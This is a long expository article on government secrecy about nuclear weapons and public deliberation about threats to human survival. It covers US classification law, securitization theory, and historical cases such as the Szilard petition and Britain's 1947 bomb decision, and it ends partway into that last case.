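# Official secrecy and public deliberation about threats to human survival

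## What official secrecy over dangerous knowledge is

Official secrecy is a government's practice of restricting information to people it has approved and punishing those who disclose it to anyone else. Governments do this mainly through classification, a legal decision to restrict information because its release could harm national security. They have long kept battle plans and diplomatic messages secret. Since the 1940s they have also classified knowledge about weapons able to kill a large share of humanity, which raises the question of whether secrecy also hid the danger from the people exposed to it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because it has opened more of its nuclear files than any other state.

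A dispute in 1950 illustrates how official secrecy works in practice. In January, President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Two months later, *Scientific American* was about to publish an article by the physicist Hans Bethe, who had headed theoretical physics at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war. Bethe wanted the country to reconsider and to "save humanity from this ultimate disaster", as quoted in *How an Article about the H-Bomb Landed Scientific American in the Middle*, a history reposted by the site Bunk. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, objected to several sentences. According to *Scientific American*'s own later account, a commission agent named Alvin Ryan burned 3,000 printed copies on 20 March and supervised the melting of four printing plates. *Security Classification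 of Information*, Quist's history of the American system, describes a request from the commission, with which the magazine complied. The editor, Gerard Piel, said that the deleted statements included material already in print, according to *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (Physics Today, 1950).

The magazine still published Bethe's plea, without the cut lines. In the same month, Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) covered the scientific, moral and political sides of the weapon in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But the AEC had also ordered its own scientists not to discuss even the weapon's unclassified technical aspects. That order probably limited the debate more than burning the uncut copies did, since it silenced many of the people best placed to check what Bethe wrote.

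### How classification works

Presidents have written most American secrecy rules by executive order, and Congress has added statutes on particular points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets out the procedure.

Classification starts with an official who holds "original classification authority". The president, the vice president and the heads of agencies have this authority, and they can designate others or delegate it in writing. The official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and it falls under one of eight subjects, which include military plans, intelligence methods, scientific matters relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also reasonably expect its release to damage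 national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected damage is less than serious, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". An official in significant doubt should leave the information unclassified, though the order gives no one a right to go to court over this rule. Nobody may classify information to hide a crime or spare an agency embarrassment.

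To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that he or she is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A need to know means that the person's duties require the information, so an officer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines is not entitled to see bomber plans. A few senior officials can set up special access programmes, which have stricter entry rules, for exceptionally vulnerable information.

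Most people who mark documents as classified are applying decisions already made by others, which the order calls derivative classification. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarizes classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, and needs no classification authority to do so. Employees also apply classification guides, in which agencies list the facts to protect and the level for each. A document that draws on several sources inherits the longest period of secrecy among them, so one early decision can determine how long many later documents stay secret.

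Every original decision to classify is supposed to carry an end date, normally within 10 years and at most 25. Records of permanent historical value open automatically at 25 years, reviewed or not, unless an agency head exempts them. Exemptions may cover, among other things, information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, war plans still in effect, and parts of older plans that current ones still contain. Most of the remaining records should open at 50 years, though "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction" may stay closed. At 75 years, an agency needs an interagency panel's approval to keep anything closed. Declassification is slower in practice. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) in an interview for the *Bulletin* that some records stay secret only because nobody has taken the time to review them.

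People inside the system may challenge a classification, and the order encourages them to. An outsider can ask an agency for a mandatory review of a particular document and can appeal to the same panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House. Anyone can also request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* recounts how a FOIA request eventually brought out Bethe's uncut text. Two rules favour people who already know roughly what they are looking for. A request for mandatory review must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, and an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is itself classified.

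### Why nuclear knowledge has its own law

Nuclear weapons have had a separate statute since August 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, of December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only the "related technical information". Quist reports that legislators found the line between the two hard to draw. News of Soviet atomic espionage in Canada then pushed them towards controlling everything. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the wartime Manhattan Project, had leaked the news while a congressional committee was working on the bill. Wilson (2021) suggests in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's work, that the strict version might never have existed without the leak.

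The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction) and using that material for power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Anyone who passed on this data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. The act also barred exchanging information with other nations, even on industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

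The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 law, largely because private firms wanted to build reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. The new act kept Restricted Data and explicitly added weapon design to its definition. It also made release easier. Under the 1946 law the AEC could publish only what would not "adversely affect" the common defence, while the 1954 law allows publication that carries no "undue risk" and lists "public understanding" among the reasons for spreading information. Data on the military use of weapons can move into another category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name but is open to soldiers with ordinary military clearances. The Department of Energy has administered these rules since 1977.

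Restricted Data differs in two ways from everything an executive order covers. First, nuclear data that meets the legal definition is secret as soon as it exists, whereas a war plan becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Under this doctrine, called "born secret", the government can only decide what to release. Second, the government need not own the information. Quist points out that a private person could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it, for lack of a clearance. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they stopped. Since 1998 the energy secretary or the deputy has had to determine personally and in writing that private work is Restricted Data. The first such finding came in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes by laser. The government has sued a private party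 for refusing to comply only once, when it sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, and it dropped the case. Steven Aftergood, in Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), calls the policy constitutionally questionable.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors in other fields. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government funded none of the work. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the office renews it for as long as the agency says secrecy is necessary. Inventors can be imprisoned for violating an order, but may claim compensation if they comply.

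Britain relied for most of the twentieth century on the Official Secrets Act of 1911. Its second section made it a crime for officials to disclose any official information without permission. In 1989 Parliament narrowed the offence to listed subjects such as defence and intelligence. American law also bound Britain on nuclear matters. Tony Benn, then minister of technology, complained in his diary in 1968 that Britain could not pass its nuclear technology to anyone without American consent (quoted in Shapin's *Loose Talk*, 2021).

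The Soviet Union presumed the opposite, that information was closed unless the state released it. Its censorship office, Glavlit, checked texts against a secret list of forbidden subjects before printing, and public maps omitted the towns where scientists built nuclear weapons. Soviet citizens had no law like FOIA that let them request government files.

### A system in dispute from the start

Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), which the University of Chicago Press presented as the first full history of American nuclear secrecy, argues that people inside and outside the government fought over this machinery from its first days, and that it was not simply the natural result of so terrible a weapon. Scientists started the secrecy themselves when Leo Szilard and others withheld fission results before the war project existed. Quist writes that in 1940 the civilian scientific administrators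 of the National Defense Research Committee adopted a rule that each researcher should know only his own task, to convince the armed forces that professors could keep secrets. Groves then applied it across the project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to make an exception for regular meetings where division leaders discussed one another's problems, because the work would otherwise have stalled.

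Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a technical history of the project, the Smyth Report. Its backers wanted to inform democratic debate and to define what people could safely say. Shapin relates that in September 1945 Truman told his secretary of state there was no "precious secret" to steal. An official report of 1946 proposed putting the world's uranium and thorium under international control and letting the knowledge spread, but the plan failed with the onset of the Cold War. Oppenheimer, who had helped to build the secrecy, later spoke of the "terrible inhibition of the atom", meaning the difficulty of deliberating about it in public.

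Wellerstein told D'Agostino that about three people probably wrote the Restricted Data clause, and that files from the Eisenhower years show officials disagreeing about what to release. Individuals could also reverse the practice. From 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a full list of American nuclear tests and the size of the stocks of weapons-grade plutonium, though Aftergood observes that her successors were more like her predecessors than like her. The extent of the secrecy was therefore a choice, and it is fair to ask what benefits and harms it had.

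### Three kinds of secret

Official secrecy over dangerous knowledge works differently depending on what is kept secret. The physicist Louis Ridenour explained the difference to a Senate committee in February 1946. If he thinks of a number and tells no one, nobody can find it out, but other people can measure the critical mass of uranium-235 needed for a bomb even if he keeps that figure to himself. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter on the Federation of American Scientists' website, builds on his example by contrasting plans with facts of nature. A plan is short, anyone can understand it, no outsider can deduce it, and it is out of date once the operation begins. A fact of nature takes long reports to convey, means little to a layman and never changes, and any competent laboratory can rediscover it.

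Secrets about how to make a weapon concern facts of nature and the techniques built on them. Telling the public means telling every government and group that might want to build one, and the information stays useful to them for decades. But a voter can form a view on whether a country should have hydrogen bombs without knowing the shape of their components.

Secrets about plans and effects concern how many weapons a state would use, against which targets, and what would follow. Outsiders cannot work out a target list, but the physics of blast, fire, fallout and smoke is public. Outside scientists can therefore estimate the consequences of a war they have assumed, but not of the war that planners intend. These secrets matter a great deal to citizens because they include how many people would die.

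Secrets about who decides include whether a decision is pending, who takes part in it and who can order a weapon's use. The Federation's chapter does not separate them from plans. They deserve their own heading because citizens could use them to learn whom to hold responsible, while a foreign weapon designer would learn nothing. An enemy planning to strike the leadership might still benefit from some of these secrets. Before 6 August 1945, even the United States' interest in an atomic bomb was Top Secret, so the public could not know there was anything to decide. Secrecy can also discourage discussion of matters that are no longer secret. Wellerstein says that even scholars shy away from the president's authority to use nuclear weapons because they believe too much of it is classified, although a lot of information is available.

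### The charge and the defence

The charge against official secrecy that bears on human survival runs in four steps:

1. Secrecy narrows who knows about a threat.
2. Because few people know, few people decide.
3. Because those few answer for one state, the survival of that state counts in their decisions and the survival of the species drops out.
4. The public, lacking the facts and sometimes unaware of the decision, cannot contest the outcome.

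The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1953, in a line that Shapin quotes, "Elite rule is an inevitable by-product of secrecy." "Inevitable" is too strong, because small groups also settle many matters on which every document is public. Finding a small group behind a decision therefore does not prove that classification made it small.

National governments decide what to keep secret, which suggests that secrecy serves the nation's survival rather than humanity's. The official wording gives this inference some support. Quist opens his account with a government's responsibility for "the survival of the nation and its people", and all three classification levels measure harm to national security, not to humanity. Yet the White House statement on Hiroshima justified continued secrecy as protection for the rest of the world as well as for Americans. The wording therefore can't settle whose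 survival secrecy serves, and answering that requires looking at what the planners counted.

The physicist Robert Bacher, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in a talk in March 1950 that democracy depends on citizens having the information to make an intelligent decision. William Laurence, a science reporter, printed the passage at the front of *The Hell Bomb* (1951). But figures on the American stockpile are now easy to find, and most people still don't know them. Wellerstein blames an aura of secrecy that remains after the information becomes public. A sceptic would blame ordinary lack of interest, and the two explanations imply different things about what disclosure would change.

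Defenders of secrecy argue that some knowledge is dangerous in anyone's hands, and their argument is strongest for knowledge of how to make a weapon. Bethe, whose article the AEC cut, thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which firmly opposed secrecy, also withheld hydrogen-bomb information in the 1950s because publishing it might have encouraged the arms race. Wellerstein doubts that written secrets have decided which countries got the bomb, since building one also takes industrial plant and practised skill; with a computer virus, by contrast, the written code is the weapon. He still thinks the defenders have a reasonable case. Secrecy may make a weapon slower and more expensive to build, and so buy time for diplomacy. Officials can release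 a fact later but can never take it back, and the public gains little from the release of any single technical detail, while the worst outcome is very bad. Wellerstein accepts that reasoning for each fact taken alone, but he objects to the accumulated refusals, which he thinks have isolated nuclear policy and had "a very silencing effect" on public discussion of it.

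## Why secrecy might remove a threat from public debate: the theory and its rivals

To judge whether Wellerstein is right about the silencing effect of secrecy, we need to explain how secrecy could silence a debate and what else could have silenced it.

### How an issue leaves ordinary politics

In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the main text of what other scholars call the Copenhagen School. They kept the traditional idea that security is about survival. But, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they shifted their focus from security problems to how people make something into a security problem. In this process, which they called securitization, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something valued, and an audience accepts measures it would otherwise reject.

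In *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori (2024) sets out the parts of the model, which include a speaker, a threat, an audience and a referent object, the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. The model rests on speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that studies what people do by speaking, as when a government declares war. Calling something a matter of national survival is also an act, because a speaker who succeeds may break rules that normally constrain policy. The attempt can fail, and it also has a downside, which is why Wæver compares it to raising a bet.

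The American atomic secrecy law of 1946 fits this model well. Its supporters presented the spread of atomic knowledge as a danger to the nation, and General Groves's leak about Soviet espionage made the claim more persuasive. Vuori distinguishes audiences that can lend moral support from those that can grant formal powers, and Congress was the audience that mattered here because it could grant those powers.

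Congress moved the issue from open politics to officials when it turned its consent into a standing rule that nuclear data was born secret. After that, the Atomic Energy Commission no longer had to persuade anyone that a particular fact was dangerous. Secrecy also differs from most other exceptional measures because it withholds some of the evidence people would use to judge it. People living under a curfew, by contrast, can see it, so they can judge whether they still need it and campaign to end it. This distinction is an inference from the theory, but Wæver worked on the same problem in a project he led from 2004 to 2009, which contrasted a state based on open debate with a "security state". PRIO's *Securitization, Technology and Transformation of Warfare* says the security state has "channels of power and information which bypass the public sphere".

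The theory has two limits here. First, it begins with a public claim, and officials made none about the wartime bomb project. Vuori accepts that governments can take security measures without such a claim, though they lose some trust. The theory therefore explains why Americans accepted a secrecy system after the war better than it explains how officials built the bomb. Second, the language of security can also restrain secrecy. Vuori writes that American officials could declare any state document secret before "national security" became the test, and that the new phrase narrowed their power.

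Wæver prefers "less security, more politics". He uses the term "desecuritization" for the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining. Declassification could be one way to achieve this, if people use what they learn.

### When the thing to protect is humanity

The original theory mostly concerned states and similar groups that treat one another as threats. It predicted that claims about the survival of all humanity would have trouble finding an audience. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) reconsidered this and introduced macrosecuritization, in which the referent object (the thing said to be threatened) is larger than a state. A claim on this scale can absorb many smaller ones. During the Cold War, for example, governments across the world treated local conflicts as part of the larger one.

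Vuori reports that Buzan and Wæver proposed four cases: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. Governments fighting the Cold War saw their own nuclear weapons as protection, while the campaigners saw all nuclear weapons as a danger to everyone. The law favoured the governments. Vuori observes that states have written national security into their statutes, but hardly any law gives comparable force to a global emergency. Convincing an audience that humanity is in danger therefore gives a speaker no power to open a secret file or cancel a weapon. Campaigners also often concluded that states would have to give up some sovereignty, which few officials are likely to welcome.

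Despite official secrecy, people still warned publicly that humanity was in danger. Van Munster and Sylvest (2013) describe a group of "nuclear realists" who openly published warnings that the hydrogen bomb threatened human life on the planet. The group included the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Günther Anders, the political scientist John Herz and the critic Lewis Mumford. If secrecy mattered, it must have weakened such warnings rather than prevented them, perhaps by denying the writers the plans and figures that would have made their warnings harder to dismiss.

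Vuori searched Chinese leaders' speeches, military doctrine, nuclear diplomacy and protest for arguments that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity, and found none. Yet Chinese governments have opposed nuclear weapons and called for their abolition. A state can evidently oppose these weapons without presenting humanity as what needs protection. We can learn little about secrecy from this case, because Chinese censorship covers far more than military information.

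### Would it help to protect the species instead?

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, argued that policy changes with the choice of referent object, meaning the thing to be protected. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) considers human-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He contends that treating them as matters of national security could make them worse. His reasoning is clearer in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, which contrasts the new dangers with the old means of protection: military force, the balance of power and self-help by separate states. A state that fears a rival's weapons will build its own. Each country may reasonably think it has become safer, but together they have built more weapons that could destroy them all.

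Secrecy could aggravate this problem, because cautious rivals assume a hidden arsenal is large. But hiding an arsenal can make it harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which may give both sides less reason to strike first. Sears's argument therefore supports the third step of the charge, that national decision-makers don't consider the species, more firmly than it supports any claim about secrecy.

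Sears proposed a policy of "existential security" that would put humankind first. Lewis-Jones (2025) develops a similar position in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* and criticizes the liberal international order for giving priority to maintaining the nuclear order. Both treat the danger as an objective fact. Followers of the Copenhagen School would also ask who gains authority by declaring the danger.

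Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, put that question to Sears. They doubt that anyone can speak for a single humanity, because people differ greatly in how much danger they face and cause. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers can end when a threat passes, but powers against everything that might become a threat have no obvious end. Because the habits of security policy developed within sovereign states, Hobson and Corry expect them to persist under a new slogan, and the result could be "the practices of a global security elite".

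Hobson and Corry draw their evidence from national security policy and from violence that governments have justified in the name of humanity or civilization, so it is a warning rather than a demonstration. Still, it rules out the easy remedy of asking governments to put the species before the nation. They point out that writers on existential risk already count scientific research and the spread of knowledge among the things that may need controlling. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world" paper as the most dramatic case, because it leads towards global surveillance. A government that sincerely put the species first might therefore classify more than one that put the nation first. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, goes further and questions whether survival should be the goal of nuclear politics at all, given that states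 now pursue it by threatening total annihilation.

### The democratic case against secrecy

Theorists of democracy start with the people whom a decision binds. In 1953, Robert Dahl called elite rule a by-product of secrecy. His *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) examined the case for guardianship, Plato's idea that those who know best should rule. Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument is that good decisions require sound judgment about both ends and means, and that most citizens lack this judgment but a small group of experts has it, so the experts should decide.

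Dahl attacked the premise about experts. A person may know everything about missile accuracy and have no special insight into how many deaths a country should risk to preserve its independence. Nuclear strategy also depends on guesses about a kind of war that nobody has fought. Dahl allowed that citizens may delegate decisions to experts if they can take them back, but he thought Americans had never controlled decisions about nuclear weapons. Secrecy strengthens his point, because citizens can't take back a decision they don't know about. However, he would also have objected to guardians who published everything.

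In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that a legitimate war needs the consent of the legislature, which must declare it, and of the population, which must fight it. Soldiers can refuse to fight, so a government that needs millions of them has to persuade them. A president with nuclear weapons can attack without the consent of either group, and Scarry concludes that such weapons are incompatible with democratic government. She points to occasions when presidents considered using them and the public found out only much later. But even if those discussions had been public, a president could still have launched an attack alone. Declassification would therefore not answer her main objection, which is to the weapons themselves.

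The philosopher Sissela Bok was more concerned with what secrecy does to the people who keep the secrets. In *Secrets* (1982), she argues that judgment depends on criticism and that secrecy shuts criticism out. Officials who talk only to one another can hold mistaken beliefs for years. Power makes this worse, because their mistakes then affect other people and secrecy protects them from blame. Bok thought that individuals often need secrecy to protect their privacy and their plans. But her argument implies that secrecy can harm the public even when officials mean well.

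Dennis Thompson's "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) describes a dilemma. Citizens must know about a policy to hold officials to account for it, but some policies fail if they are made public. Thompson proposes making the secrecy itself a subject of public debate. Citizens can discuss a general type of policy in advance without knowing its operational details, and they can examine particular decisions afterwards. For example, an electorate could decide whether its government may aim nuclear weapons at cities without seeing a list of targets. This solution works worst for decisions that cannot be reversed. A nuclear war that destroys the country, for instance, would leave nobody to examine the decisions that led to it.

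### What the defenders reply

Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), doubts that the usual remedies can work. The public cannot tell whether a secret is justified without seeing it, which would end the secrecy. Judges can review secrets on the public's behalf, but they usually lack the expertise to contradict officials about harm to national security. Members of Congress can review them too, but must keep what they learn to themselves, so voters cannot tell whether they have supervised the officials or deferred to them. Sagar ends up relying on officials who leak wrongdoing and journalists who publish it, though this makes him uneasy because leakers choose what to reveal and may have partisan motives.

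Sagar's argument is hard to rebut when applied to the details of intelligence operations. It is weaker when applied to whether a policy exists or roughly how many people it would kill. Officials can often disclose those facts without revealing a source or a weapon design, and voters can discuss them without a judge's help.

*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, defends secrecy on different grounds. A government may have intelligence that another state is secretly building a nuclear weapon. Giving it to international inspectors would help enforce the rules but could expose an informant or a surveillance method, so the government may keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson argue that governments share more with an international organization that can keep the intelligence secret. Their examples include the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations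 body that inspects nuclear facilities, which began to accept intelligence from member states in the early 1990s. In earlier work, they argued that publicizing violations can backfire by making other states think cheating is common.

On this view, some secrecy serves humanity by helping states control dangerous weapons together. This argument applies to secrecy that protects informants and negotiations, but it doesn't justify hiding a state's war plans from its own citizens.

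### An explanation that does without secrecy

The public might have neglected nuclear danger even if governments had published everything. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears's work, offers a two-part explanation along these lines.

One rival explanation concerns the first years of the bomb, when people disagreed about whether atomic weapons threatened humanity or called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and some politicians wanted international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The attempt at international control failed in 1946. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defences and alliances around the weapons, and officials and others had built careers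 on them. Students of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. A society can still change a technology early on, when it doesn't know enough about the effects, but by the time it does, change has become difficult.

The other part concerns probability. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but much worse when they come. Rendall (2022) develops this point in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*. He thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. If the risk is a constant *p* each year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one per cent a year, the chance is about 4 per cent over a four-year presidential term, 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries. Each president can therefore expect to leave office before a nuclear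 war happens.

Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good". People alive now enjoy its benefits, such as status and a lower expected risk of conventional war, while much of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. Each generation may gain by leaving the problem to the next, until one suffers the war. The neglect is worse because people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, and few now remember Hiroshima. Surveys have long found that many people expect a nuclear war to kill them but name other problems as more urgent.

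All of this can happen without classified documents. Rendall borrows the term "predictable surprise" for a disaster that decision-makers had all the information they needed to foresee. He draws a comparison with COVID-19. Experts had warned publicly of a pandemic for years, and governments were still unprepared. Openness might not have produced adequate precautions against nuclear war either.

Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at bargaining between states. States are uncertain about a new technology's effects and differ in their capacity to use it, so they struggle to agree on common rules. Agreement becomes easier with time, but by then society has adapted to the technology. Rabitz's analysis and the 2026 article both predict weak regulation, at first for lack of agreement and later because of lock-in.

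Some of these explanations partly depend on secrecy. Early disagreement matters because it uses up the period when change is easy. Wartime secrecy also used up part of that period, since the public learned of the bomb only after the United States had built and used it. Secrecy about the effects of a war may have made such a war harder to picture, which is one of Rendall's reasons for neglect. His argument about future generations, however, would hold even if everyone had perfect information. The accounts can therefore all be partly true, and the useful question is how much secrecy contributed.

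### Observations that could separate the accounts

The explanations lead to different expectations about what happened, and later evidence can support some of them against others.

| What to observe | If secrecy kept the threat out of debate | If a national frame did | If low yearly risk and lock-in did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials release a war plan or a casualty estimate | Debate grows and stays more active than before | People discuss the nation's losses and overlook everyone else's | Attention fades quickly and policy stays the same |
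| Cleared officials read the full files | They are more alarmed than the public, and some try to change policy | They count harm to their own state and leave out the species | They recognize the danger but postpone action or judge the alternatives worse |
| Open science describes a comparable threat | It gets more debate and preparation than a secret threat | Governments prepare for the effects at home | Governments and the public neglect it in much the same way |
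| Public concern rises | The rise follows a leak or a declassification | The rise follows a change in relations with a rival | The rise follows a crisis or another vivid event |
| Officials record why they withheld something | They mention the public's likely reaction | They mention the advantage to an enemy | Their reasons have little effect on the debate |

Bok's argument has to be tested separately. If secrecy damages judgment, classified studies should contain errors that outsiders would have caught, and those errors should last longer than similar ones in open research. Carnegie and Carson's argument implies that exposing sources is harmful, so governments should share less with inspectors they do not trust to protect those sources.

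Public reaction to the release of a secret can mislead in both directions, even though it seems the cleanest test of whether secrecy prevented debate. Officials usually declassify a war plan decades after it has lapsed, when its targets and even the enemy may no longer exist. A public that shows little interest then might have cared a great deal had it known at the time. Officials also sometimes release a document because journalists or legislators are already demanding it, in which case the debate caused the disclosure. Leaks about a policy still in force are better evidence, especially if their timing had little to do with existing public concern. The releases that matter most concern plans, expected deaths and who made the decisions, not weapon designs.

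## Case histories: who took part in secret decisions about the bomb

Historians can now read many of the papers behind the early decisions about nuclear weapons, including objections that the public could not see at the time. They can use these papers to check whether only a few people knew about the decisions, whether only a few therefore made them, and whether those few considered only their own nation. The table lists five decisions, starting with the most closed.

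| Decision | Who took part | Main objections on paper | When the public could read them | What the objectors wanted to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb, 1945 | The president, senior officials and officers, a few scientists | Franck Report, Szilard petition | 1946 with cuts; after 1958 | The nation and other nations |
| Building a British bomb, 1947 | Six ministers | Patrick Blackett's memorandum of 1945 | 1974 | Britain |
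| Building the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The president, three officials, their advisers | Advisory committee's report | Extracts in 1954, most of it in 1974 | Humanity, and the nation |
| Banning tests in the air, 1954–63 | Governments, under public pressure | Articles, petitions, measurements | At once | People exposed to fallout |
| International control, 1946 | Governments at the United Nations | Speeches and rival plans | At once | Humanity, and each nation |

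### The use of the bomb, 1945

Harry Truman learned of the atomic bomb 12 days after he became president (Roebke 2021, *To the Grave*). Shapin reports that near the end of the project, General Groves counted seven members of Congress whom officials had told about it. Perhaps one in a hundred of the project's employees knew its purpose. The men in charge wanted secrecy partly because of the enemy, but they also worried that politicians who knew about the project might stop paying for it.

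Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, led the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientific administrators that advised on using the bomb. Four physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised the committee. On 1 June 1945 it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, one of the four physicists, briefed his staff at the Chicago laboratory the next day. A flurry of activity followed, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the site atomicarchive.com.

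Nine days later, seven Chicago scientists finished a protest, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that other countries would have the bomb within years whatever the United States concealed, so only an international agreement could protect anyone. They also argued that a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States might then use it in war if the United Nations and American opinion approved.

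The report's support for openness was conditional, however. If agreement looked unlikely, it said, the United States should put off even a demonstration, so that rivals would start later and have to guess whether the bomb worked. The report also discussed the vulnerability of American cities at length, and its reasoning took into account both the nation and the rest of the world.

Franck's group suspected that Americans would oppose a surprise attack if they understood the weapon, because polls had shown opposition to using poison gas. In August 1945, after the bombings, Gallup found that 85 per cent approved of them. The group was concerned with what people would think before an attack, and these respondents had just seen the war end, but the poll gives little reason to think that an informed public would have stopped the attack.

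In July Leo Szilard made a moral appeal to Truman. Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked him not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the terms for Japan and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine Chicago colleagues signed with him. In a covering letter, *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told them that they had a greater responsibility because the public did not know about the bomb and only they could form an opinion. At the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, 67 people signed a version that asked for a demonstration first. The army then stopped its circulation there because the text implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), also from the National Museum, adds that few people were able to sign because the project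 told each worker only about his own task.

Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge and later went through the file at the National Archives, traced the petition's path in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard handed it to Compton on 19 July. It then passed through Colonel Kenneth Nichols and General Groves to Stimson's office, arriving on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and an assistant filed it. In a May 1946 memorandum, the War Department gave three reasons for not sending it on: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to speak through their panel, and the president was abroad.

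Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to Truman, but with a comment that they broadly supported the existing plans. He relied on a poll of the Chicago scientists. Fifteen per cent wanted whatever military use would end the war soonest, and 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Nichols later combined these figures to report that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. *U.S. News and World Report* instead added the 46 per cent to those who wanted a demonstration in the United States, and reported that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration first. In 1945, nobody outside the project could dispute Nichols's interpretation of the poll.

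Some dissent did reach Truman. Knebel and Bailey, in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, reported in 1963 from newly opened files that he never received the petitions, but that he apparently did receive a protest from an engineer named Brewster and a dissent by Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy. Bard also made his case to Truman in person. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Gest agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for a petition to stop it. Secrecy kept most objectors from the president, but he would probably have made the same decision if he had met them.

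The effect of secrecy on the later debate is easier to document. After the surrender, Szilard tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it classified Secret again. An officer told Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Nichols warned him in a letter that "loose talk and speculation" endangered the nation's future and that the Espionage Act still applied. The petition stayed closed until at least 1958, and the stamp on one cover letter dates its release to 1961.

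Franck's report came out sooner, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1946, but with cuts. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the versions. Where the report described a weapon "a million times" more destructive than the rocket bomb, the censors changed the figure to a thousand, possibly to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb. They also removed purely political sentences, including a warning that this way of introducing the bomb could destroy all chance of agreement. Wellerstein deciphered one heavily obliterated line only in 2014, and it appears to express a fear that other nations would regard the United States as "a nascent Germany". Congress was debating atomic energy at the time of the censorship, and the sentences removed contained no information about how to build a bomb.

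### Britain's bomb, 1947

On 8 January 1947, a committee of six ministers called GEN 163 decided that Britain would build its own bomb. Prime Minister Clement Attlee chaired the committee and left out Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, who had both objected to the cost of the atomic programme the previous autumn. The full cabinet did not discuss the decision, and Parliament did not know about it.

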